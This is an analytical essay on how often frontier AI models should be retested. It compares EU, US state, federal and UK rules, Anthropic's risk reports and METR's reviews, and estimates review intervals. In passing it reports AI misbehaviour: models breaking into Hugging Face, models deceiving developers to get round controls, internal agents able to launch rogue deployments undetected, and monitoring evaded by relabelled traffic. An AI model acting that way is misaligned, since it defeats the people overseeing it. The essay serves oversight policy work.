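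The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The statute sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so a company could hire its first auditor in 2028 and publish neither document until 2029.

The Illinois law calls for an audit of a company's compliance with the section on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The auditor doesn't have to test a model. An audit could find that the company skipped a test it had promised, but it could also report full compliance if the company ran a poor test that its framework allowed.

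Finding auditors may also be hard. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the law requires. The delay until 2028 gives companies time to look, but it also means the rest of the law is in force for a year without an audit.

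### Deadlines after an incident

Under the EU Code, a company's deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. It has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, which includes having a reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm. The first report covers what happened and what the company is doing about it. Until the company has resolved the incident, it must send an update at least every four weeks. It must then send a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

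California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. In Illinois, that period starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. All three states cut the limit to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The definition of an incident matters more than the number of hours a company has to report it, so Illinois's shorter deadlines do not necessarily make its law stricter than the EU Code. In California and Illinois, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or injury. Legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53. Under the EU Code, the theft of weights is a serious breach whether or not it causes death or injury,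 and a company must report it within five days.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 shows how the EU and California reporting rules differ. A cyberattack by a company's own models fits the EU's five-day category quite easily. California's thresholds for harm do not appear to be met, because nobody died or was injured and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. California's remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but it excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit that deception. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could argue that a cybersecurity test that went wrong falls inside the exclusion.

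Neither the California nor the Illinois law requires a new test after an incident. Under the EU Code, an incident that materially undermines the company's safety case leads to a new full assessment.

### Federal testing in the United States

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that called for a voluntary testing framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed the framework by the deadline. Before a model's public release, the tests measure whether it can carry out cyberattacks. They don't replace a broader assessment that covers other risks, such as biological ones.

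Under the order, the government can have access to a model up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Because 30 days is a maximum, a company that offered access two days before release could still say it had taken part. The order also disclaims any licensing requirement.

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them 19 days later, on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice, because a company that has seen the government force a competitor to withdraw its models will hesitate to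 release one against the government's wishes.

The arrangement partly resembles a licensing system, but it lacks the published conditions and the deadline for the authority's answer that such a system normally has. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A company can't plan a test around conditions it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether a model went on sale because it passed a test or because nobody objected.

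Congress has three major proposals before it, and none of them is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ most in when the government would step in:

- **FRONTIER Act (a bill, not law).** Representative Lori Trahan's revised version provides for evaluations but sets no binding federal safety standards.
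- **MONITOR Act (a bill, not law).** Senator Adam Schiff's proposal would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. Of the three, it fixes the clearest date for a decision.
- **SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft, not law).** Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, where they could see a model well before release. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

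### Britain

Britain has no dedicated AI law, so developers have no legal deadline for giving the AI Security Institute access to a model. Nor is there a dedicated law on any of the three subjects of *Guardrails for growth*, a UK committee report from November 2026: powers of access to models, companies' internal use of them, and evidence before release. Business Quarter reported in December 2026 that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. Until there is a law, the institute's test dates depend on what it can agree with each company.

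### The duties side by side

In this table, "test" marks a duty that requires someone to evaluate a model, and "document" marks a duty that a company can meet with paperwork alone.

| Rules and status | Lifecycle tests | Periodic duties | Event-driven duties | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU Code of Practice** (voluntary; the Act behind it has been enforceable for new models since August 2026) | Test: light evaluations at points the developer chooses, then a full assessment before release | Test: reassessment every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions. Document: framework assessment every 12 months | Test: reassessment when a change or incident undermines the safety case. Document: incident report in 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Under the AI Act, recalls and fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
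| **California SB 53** (in force) | Document: report at release | Document: internal-use summary every three months; framework review every year | Document: incident report in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million |
| **New York RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | Document: report at release | Document: registration renewed every two years | Document: incident report in 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
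| **Illinois SB 315** (from January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028) | Document: report at release | Document: internal-use summary every three months; framework review, independent audit and registration every year | Document: incident report in 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| **US federal framework** (voluntary) | Test: cyber abilities, with access up to 30 days before release | None known | None known | None for declining |
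| **FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals** (not law) | Test: government evaluations; under MONITOR, approval before release | SAFE AI: evaluators inside companies | Power to block dangerous models | None while they remain proposals |
| **United Kingdom** (no dedicated law) | Test: by agreement with the AI Security Institute | None | None | None |

A $1 million fine is only 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and far less for the largest developers. California's legislators cut the maximum from $10 million while drafting the bill. An early version of New York's law allowed $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. A company deciding whether to delay a release to run a promised test is more likely to worry about publicity or a federal order to withdraw the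 model than about a state fine.

### Where internal use is left out

The EU Code covers internal use in principle. A signatory may develop or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and "use" includes the company's own. But the first full assessment is due only before the model goes on the market. Until then, the company has to run only lighter evaluations, at points it chooses. A careful company would make the start of staff access one of those points. If the model never goes on the market, the Code appears to set no date for a full assessment.

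In California and Illinois, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so a company can give a model to all its staff without publishing a transparency report. Its framework must still describe how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and how it reviews its assessments before using a model extensively internally. If SB 53 had applied during GPT-4's half-year of internal use, California might have received two quarterly summaries of assessments before the public saw anything. The duty to send summaries covers "any assessment", so a company that made none during a quarter might have nothing to send.

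California keeps companies' summaries of their internal-use assessments confidential. According to the State Assembly's analysis, legislators removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements and had companies send the summaries to the state instead. Secrecy protects details of unreleased models, but it also prevents outside researchers from finding mistakes in the assessments. Illinois keeps the summaries confidential too, but from 2028 auditors there will be able to check whether a company wrote them and followed its own rules for internal use. Until then, no state law requires a company to let an independent auditor examine how its staff use unreleased models.

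## Setting the calendar of periodic reviews

A periodic review happens on a set date, so it covers even the models that a company never releases. In 2026 Anthropic put its own risk assessments on a schedule, and METR designed its assessments of whole companies to recur on a schedule too.

### Why a programme might rely on the calendar

An event-driven test happens only if somebody notices the event, and some failures are easy to miss. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's second risk report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. These filters screen conversations for dangerous requests, in this case for help with chemical and biological weapons. A trigger such as "retest if the filter fails" would not have prompted a test, because nobody knew the filter had failed.

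Scheduled reviews don't guarantee that a company will find a problem either. Anthropic activated these safeguards in May 2025, so an eleven-month gap in them can hardly have ended before April 2026. The company's first risk report, in February 2026, must therefore have missed it. But a second report was due regardless, and Anthropic used it to correct the first.

Repeating reviews also lets readers compare them. The same blogger notes that between the two reports Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company was also less confident than before about automated research, because its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models now score too near the top for the tests to tell them apart. Reading both reports shows that one risk is rising and that the tests for another are becoming less useful, while the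 second report alone would have shown only a low risk.

A reviewer who comes back can check whether the company fixed what the last review found, and knowing this affects what staff do in the meantime. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, saw a mild version of this effect after the company published an account of its safeguards in 2025. When colleagues discussed loosening a filter or granting an exemption, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This is one insider's impression, but it is believable, and a one-time review could not have the same effect.

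Evaluators can also plan their staffing around a calendar. If an office reviews twelve companies twice a year, it can start two reviews a month and keep the same people busy all year. Release dates slip, and several may fall in the same two weeks, so an office that tests only at release can't know how many people it will need in a given month.

### Greenblatt's case for quarterly disclosure

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argues that companies should have to publish information about risk on a calendar schedule rather than with each release. He thinks the same question of timing arises for other safety requirements and for voluntary practice. Tying disclosure to releases would be easier, because companies already test a model and publish a description of it at that point, but Greenblatt thinks this approach has serious drawbacks.

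He first argues that companies are in a great hurry to release models, and that a release is complicated enough already. Anything that can delay one comes under heavy pressure to finish on time, even if its quality suffers. A risk analysis required before release is therefore likely to be poor, and the safety researchers who write it could have spent those weeks better.

Greenblatt also thinks that most of the risk probably comes from internal use, so a rule tied to release comes too late for the main danger. He worries that even people who know internal use is risky will act as if release were the moment that matters, because all their procedures are built around it.

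A rule tied to releases is awkward to extend to models that a company doesn't release. This matters little while internal models are only slightly ahead of public ones, but the gap could grow if companies became more secretive or if AI sped up their research. Heavier duties at release could also widen it by giving companies another reason not to release their best models. Greenblatt is most concerned about internal models more than a year ahead of public ones, measured at the 2025 rate of progress, especially if engineers at these companies have by then become managers of teams of AI agents.

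He proposes instead that companies report every quarter or, as a second choice, within a fixed period after each release, such as a month. He would shorten the interval between quarterly reports if AI began to speed up AI research substantially. The quarterly report would also cover an unreleased model if it was clearly more capable than anything the company had released and staff had used it for longer than a set period. To limit the burden, this requirement could apply only above some absolute level of capability, and the company could wait a few months before publishing to avoid revealing its next product.

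Disclosure before internal use begins would come before most of the risk from each model, but for now Greenblatt rejects requiring it, because the rush would be worse, the stages of training and internal use are getting harder to separate, and companies would resist publishing facts about unreleased models. These are good reasons not to publish before internal use, but they are weaker reasons not to test then, since a company can test a model before its staff use it and publish the results in the next quarterly report.

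Greenblatt predicts that, despite his argument, regulators and companies will by default add more and more requirements to the release cycle. He concedes that this may not be a mistake if no other routine proves workable.

### What a review after the fact cannot do

The calendar's main weakness is that a review may come too late to stop a release. If a company releases a dangerous model in January and the reviewers report in March, customers have had the model for two months. If the company published the weights, it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded, whatever the reviewers find.

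Greenblatt concedes that a company reporting on a fixed cycle relies on what it learned from its last model to judge whether the next one is safe. Suppose it reports on 1 January and its staff start using a stronger model on 1 February. Until the April report, the public can judge the new model only from information about the old one. He accepts this as long as progress is fairly slow and continuous and the company keeps a safety buffer, the margin between what the safeguards can handle and what the latest model can do. He says the safeguards should be good enough for any model the company has a reasonable chance of training in the next several months, ideally the next six. If progress became too fast for anyone to maintain this buffer, companies would have to report more often.

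He also points out that Anthropic's earlier policy depended on the same kind of buffer. The policy required stronger security only after an evaluation that the company had to run before release, but someone could have stolen the model at any time after training.

Periodic reviews need to be combined with other checks for irreversible steps, above all the publication of weights. They work better for decisions that are still open, such as how much access internal agents have, whether the monitoring is good enough, and whether the next training run should go ahead. Many of the important decisions are of this kind in a company that uses its models heavily in its own research.

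### The rules in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the most developed example of a company scheduling its own assessments. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. This version commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a model.

Each report describes the company's models and actions as of a coverage date, which can be at most 30 days before publication. Anthropic introduced this date in July so that authors could write a thorough report without having to add the latest changes at short notice. This should relieve some of the rush that Greenblatt describes, but the information in a report can be a month old at publication.

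Each report covers all models that the public can use. It also covers an internal model if, by the time of publication, Anthropic has determined that the model could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of the models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Although the policy covers risks from chemical and biological weapons, its test for internal models does not include them. An internal model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but no more autonomous than its predecessor would therefore apparently not have to appear.

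The report sets out the evidence on each model's abilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place, and Anthropic's reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic must also say where its practice departed from what the last report described, and whether any decision since then to start using an in-scope model internally still looks reasonable. This answers part of the objection about timing, because although the report can't reverse the decision, the executives who made it know that they will have to defend it in public within months.

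Anthropic must publish an analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. The second is when it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research, in which case it has 30 days to publish. Both comparisons are with models the company has already analysed in public, so a series of small increases should still lead to a new analysis once they add up to a significant one. The second rule has a weakness, because the 30 days begin only when the company makes its determination, and the policy sets no deadline for that.

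The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve the report and then pass it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside the board. At least 200 employees receive an unredacted copy. In a full external review, outside experts receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Their comments arrive after the executives have approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to move the outside review ahead of the board's.

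Anthropic has to arrange such a review only if the trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model able to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and the company has cut so much from the public version that an outsider couldn't judge its conclusions. Karnofsky has defended this high bar by saying that the practice is experimental and risky for the company, which would have little recourse against an unreasonable reviewer with access to its secrets. He has also said that the bar should ideally be somewhat lower.

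About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review doesn't assess whether the company's judgements about risk were right, so a company that published every report on time could pass even if each report reached the wrong conclusion.

Anthropic's first policy set a faster cycle, with a full evaluation every three months. In 2024 the company doubled the interval to six months because frequent testing was making the tests worse. That experience complicates Greenblatt's proposal, because a fixed schedule can evidently lead to rushed testing too. His quarterly duty is lighter, though, since a company can report what it already knows without repeating every test.

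### What the reports replaced

In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic made if-then commitments to have certain safeguards in place, or pause, if a model reached a certain level of capability. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause and introduced the scheduled risk reports. People disagree about whether this was a good trade.

Karnofsky's first argument for the change is that the old rules made it harder for Anthropic to judge its models impartially. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to stop or slow down until it had safeguards that, in his view, no company could build in the time available. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models had not crossed those thresholds. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but he wanted a process in which an honest answer had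 less drastic consequences for the company. A report that only describes the risk gives its writers less reason to understate it.

Karnofsky also came to think that the thresholds could not do what people expected of them. Anthropic (2026) gives biology as the example. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before the studies finished. Karnofsky calls this a grey zone and expects companies to stay in it for a long time. He believes that a company that paused there on its own would look alarmist and let less careful competitors move ahead.

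His third reason applies to rigid promises in general. A company that makes a binding commitment for conditions two years away may commit itself to the wrong thing, and its staff then spend their time meeting the letter of it. He preferred difficult but achievable goals, which Anthropic now publishes in a separate roadmap, and he thinks the embarrassment of missing a public goal is enough to make people work for it.

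Critics replied that the firm conditions for pausing were the whole point. Some had defended the company or made career decisions believing it would stop if danger passed a set level, and they saw the change as a broken promise. Others pointed out that publishing information about a risk does not by itself reduce it. They argued that if the most safety-minded developer no longer has to show that its risks are low before going ahead, other companies will treat that as normal.

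Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, take a position between these two. They were worried that dropping the pause commitment would make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they doubt that a report defending deployment despite finding the risk too high would cause as much alarm as a pause. They also point out that the old commitment had an escape clause, so it was never as firm as many people believed. In the end they preferred honesty about what the company would do, and they valued the coverage of internal models, which no other frontier company reported on in such a structured way. They still object that Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

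Karnofsky is probably right that people assess a risk more honestly when the answer won't shut down their employer. But an honest review with no consequences can still change nothing. A review could be honest and still have consequences if the company described the risk and somebody else decided what must follow. Anthropic says in its policy that third parties should ideally judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. No third party yet has the power to act on its judgement.

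### The first two reports

Anthropic published its first report with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and its second on 14 August, 171 days later and close to the six-month limit. The table of contents of the second, the 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), lists notes on unreleased models and an analysis that names one model as Claude Mythos 5 and another only as "Model 2". The report also has a section in which Claude reviews the risk assessment, which is an interesting experiment but not an independent review.

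METR reviewed the section on risks from automated research in each report, although the policy did not require a review. Anthropic had argued in February that its models posed very low catastrophic risk in this area, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. For the August report, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

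These disagreements are substantial, and they are the best evidence so far that an outside reviewer adds something to a company's own report. But they were published late. METR published its first review on 8 May, ten weeks after the report it covered. The second appeared on 5 November, nearly twelve weeks after the report it covered and sixteen weeks after the date the judgement applied to. By then METR had already published an evaluation of another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5. These delays broke no rule, because the reviews were voluntary and the policy's 30 days run from the day a reviewer receives the report. Still, four months is a long delay if the reviews are meant to give the public early warning.

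Redaction limits what readers can do with such a review. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) alongside the second review, based on unusually deep access to the company. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate concern, and METR had the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Readers who want to compare October 2026 with a later date will still have to rely largely on METR's word.

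The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an external review of the August report and had not used it. He wants the trust to request one next time at the latest. He also finds it odd that the reports leave cyberattacks out of their core threats. The omission is hard to defend after the break-in at Hugging Face, and it shows that the list of subjects matters as much as the interval between reviews, since more frequent reviews don't help with a danger that isn't on the list.

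### METR's reviews of whole companies

METR's pilot, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), applied the same questions to four developers, whereas a company's own report covers one developer in that developer's terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. They also supplied non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026 and was not tied to any developer's release date.

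METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on which non-public facts could appear, and then published a joint report that the companies had no right to veto. The joint report concluded that internal agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make one highly robust. METR expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the coming months. If that forecast was right, evidence about the March models would be a weak guide to the autumn models, so one of Greenblatt's conditions for accepting a calendar was already in doubt in the spring.

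The pilot's terms show how much a voluntary review depends on goodwill. Any company could leave without explanation any time before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not have disclosed that it had left. Companies could redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It stands by its findings but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

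Holding the review regularly would fix some of these problems without any change in the rules. Outsiders would notice if one of the four companies in the first edition were missing from the second, whereas they would not have known if a fifth had dropped out of the first. The reluctance to compare companies also matters less once readers can compare each company with its own earlier results.

METR said in the first edition that it tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Its later page, *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, lists a second exercise from August to October, a period that includes its October work at Anthropic. METR now proposes to study three subjects at each developer: the company's internal incidents and whether training may be hiding evidence of worse misalignment, whether internal agents could do serious harm without anybody catching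 them, and how much AI is speeding up the company's own progress. If METR keeps asking the same questions and the companies keep agreeing to take part, the series of answers may prove more useful than any single edition.

### Different intervals for different layers

A single review interval would be too long for some findings and too short for others. Gomez and colleagues, in their work on internal audit, compare annual, quarterly, ad hoc and continuous audits. Their ranking of how long findings last suggests combining these, with the least frequent reviews for governance, more frequent ones for the systems around the model, and the most frequent for the model itself. The systems need more than one interval, because agents' permissions tend to change sooner than core logging does.

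A developer that followed this reasoning might adopt a calendar like the one below. The intervals are starting points, and a company whose models improve quickly would need shorter ones in the lower rows.

| What the review covers | Regular review | What the reviewer compares with last time | What should not wait for the next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Governance** | Every year | Who can approve or stop a release, what the board heard, whether staff followed the written policy | A new safety policy, or the departure of someone who holds a veto |
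| **Core systems** | Every year | Logging, access control, protection of the weights | A theft or a serious breach |
| **Fast-changing systems** | Every quarter | Permissions of internal agents, gaps in monitoring, exemptions from filters | A large increase in what agents can reach |
| **Models and their safeguards** | Every three to six months, with automated checks in between | Dangerous abilities of the strongest internal model, resistance to current jailbreaks | A clearly stronger model, or a new way round the safeguards |

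A yearly governance review gives the auditor time to interview people and follow a few decisions from start to finish. Repeating it every quarter would mostly produce the same findings and tire the people being interviewed. Permissions and monitoring are narrow enough to check quarterly. A reviewer can compare last quarter's list of what internal agents could access with today's and ask who approved each addition. Reviewers should also retest known monitoring faults every quarter, such as the relabelled traffic that Anthropic's monitoring missed.

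For the model itself, scheduled reviews alone are not frequent enough. Brundage and colleagues estimate that some findings last only days or weeks, and nobody can repeat a full assessment that quickly. The regular review can still bring the evidence together and judge the overall risk, but automated tests and on-site evaluators have to catch what changes between reviews. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. They could tell Anthropic which parts of its last risk report are out of date when it prepares the next one, and could read the evidence that the company removes from the public version.

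Anthropic's arrangements already come close to this pattern, with a compliance review about once a year, quarterly updates to the board on reported breaches of the policy, risk reports every three to six months, and separate analyses for much stronger models. But the arrangements don't set fixed dates. Because the company can choose when to publish a risk report within a three-month window, it could publish one shortly before its staff start using a stronger model and then have nearly half a year until the next full report. The separate analysis would cover the new model only if Anthropic judged it significantly riskier. Announcing the coverage dates a year or two ahead would be a small burden for the company, and outsiders could then see whenever it moved one.

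## Working out how often to retest

Anthropic's interval of three to six months and Greenblatt's quarterly cycle are both judgements. Simple arithmetic can show whether intervals of that length are reasonable, by roughly estimating how long a safety buffer will last, how long a problem is likely to go unnoticed, and when one more review is no longer worth doing. Several of the numbers below are illustrative, and a developer would have to replace them with its own.

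### How long the safety buffer lasts

This calculation needs a measure of ability that grows at a fairly steady rate. The best known is METR's time horizon. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it would succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

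Let C be the time horizon of a developer's strongest model, and let T be the limit, meaning the horizon beyond which the present safeguards would no longer be good enough. If horizons double every d months, the developer's models reach the limit after

d × log₂(T/C) months,

where log₂(T/C) is the number of doublings between C and T. Take C as 27 hours and T, for illustration, as 108 hours. That is two doublings, or 7.2 months. The developer also needs time to run the next test and add safeguards. If that takes two months, the test must start within 5.2 months. With a doubling time of 7 months, which was METR's estimate in early 2025, the developer would have had 12 months. On these numbers a yearly review would just have been enough at the old rate, and a review every six months is too slow at the new one.

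Two months is fairly short. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring one model's horizon typically takes at least one to two weeks. The runs should take about a day, but staff also have to set up access, repair broken tasks and check whether the model cheated. That leaves six or seven weeks for building and testing safeguards.

The 5.2 months run from the day evaluators measured C, not from the publication date. This interval shrinks quickly as capability grows. Once the strongest model reaches 54 hours, only one doubling remains and the next test must start within 1.6 months. Above about 73 hours, there is no time left for another test, and the developer should already be adding safeguards. A fixed interval therefore suits a company far from its limit, but a company close to it should use each result to set the date of the next test.

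A company that prefers a fixed interval can use the same formula to find the buffer it needs. With two months' preparation and a doubling time of 3.6 months, a six-month interval is safe only if the safeguards could handle a model with 4.7 times the current time horizon. For a three-month interval, the factor is 2.6.

### Which growth rate to use

METR has published several doubling times, and they lead to quite different retesting intervals. All the rows below use the same limit and the same two months' preparation. The middle two rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimated the trend in January with more tasks.

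| Estimate | Doubling time | Time to reach the limit | Next test must start within |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's original trend, 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 14 months | 12 months |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 8.6 months | 6.6 months |
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 5.8 months | 3.8 months |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 5.2 months |

Part of the variation comes from the choice of tasks. METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days for models since 2023, then 131 days after it revised the task set. The newer figure has a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, which puts the start of the next test 5.0 to 8.6 months away. A developer should plan around the faster end of the range, because testing too late could mean running a model that the safeguards can't handle, while testing a little too early costs some money.

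The formula also requires d to stay constant, and it may not. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the main estimate from METR's October assessment of Anthropic, which is that progress is about 1.9 times as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3. That estimate relies on an index of many benchmarks, so it doesn't convert directly into a doubling time for task length. But if the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to 1.8, the 5.2 months would become 1.6.

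Mowshowitz adds that the speed-up is clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models, a good reason to measure C on the strongest internal model. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers what would happen if the acceleration compounded, with each model speeding up work on the next. A naive extrapolation then gives superintelligence within a year. No practical review schedule could keep up with that, so a developer that saw it happening would need to slow training rather than test more often.

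### Why task length is only a stand-in for danger

A time horizon of 108 hours does not by itself make a model dangerous. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A tenfold difference equals a year's progress at the current doubling time, so a buffer calculated from coding tasks could be badly wrong for biology. A developer worried about pathogens needs a separate measure and limit.

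The tasks are also tidier than most real work, since they are self-contained and a computer can usually score the result. The writer Ramez Naam thinks this makes the trend very misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

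These are good reasons to doubt that a model with a 27-hour horizon can do 27 hours of any job. They are less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an attacker can usually tell at once whether an attempt worked, as METR's scoring software can, and can try again if it didn't. A model that succeeds once in ten tries could do a lot of harm if each try takes little time or money and nobody notices the failures, yet a task with that success rate is well beyond the model's 50% horizon.

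T is probably the weakest number in the formula. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Until a company says what its safeguards can handle, nobody can work out when its models will exceed that limit. If the company published even its best guess at T, outsiders could challenge it.

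### Measurement error and sudden jumps

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would shift the 5.2-month wait until the next test by about three weeks. The horizon estimates were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the 27-hour estimate were wrong by that much, the next test could be due in as little as 0.9 months or as much as 9.5.

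Much of this error cancels if T and C are measured on the same tasks. Suppose a developer has shown that its safeguards hold against a model that METR's method puts at 108 hours. If the method overstates every horizon by a factor of two, it doubles both T and C, so T/C stays the same. The error affects T/C in full when T comes from another source, such as an expert's view that an attack would take a skilled person three weeks.

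Long tasks make the problem worse because evaluators have few of them and rarely have people complete them. On METR's older task set, measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November set has longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

Progress also comes in jumps, because companies finish models one at a time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, describes a jump that made her January forecasts for software engineering look much too conservative. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that increase would take four and a half months. Some of it may have been noise, since the confidence interval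 for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range equal to 13 months of progress at the same rate.

Another reason to expect uneven progress is that difficulty for AI does not always rise with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking a person 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose more steadily with task length, but nobody yet has enough long tasks to know whether this holds from 27 hours to 108.

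A simple precaution is to subtract the largest recent jump ahead of the trend. Opus 4.6 arrived about two months early, and subtracting that from 5.2 months leaves 3.2 months, which is close to quarterly testing.

### How long a change goes unnoticed

A company can be well below its limit and still have a filter that fails or an agent with permissions nobody meant to give it. If reviews happen every P days and such a fault is equally likely to begin on any day, the next review comes an average of P/2 days after the fault begins. With reviews every 90 days, the average delay is 45 days and the longest is 90.

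Now suppose a trigger catches 70% of such faults and brings a review in 14 days. The other 30% wait for the calendar. The average delay becomes

0.7 × 14 + 0.3 × 45 = 23.3 days,

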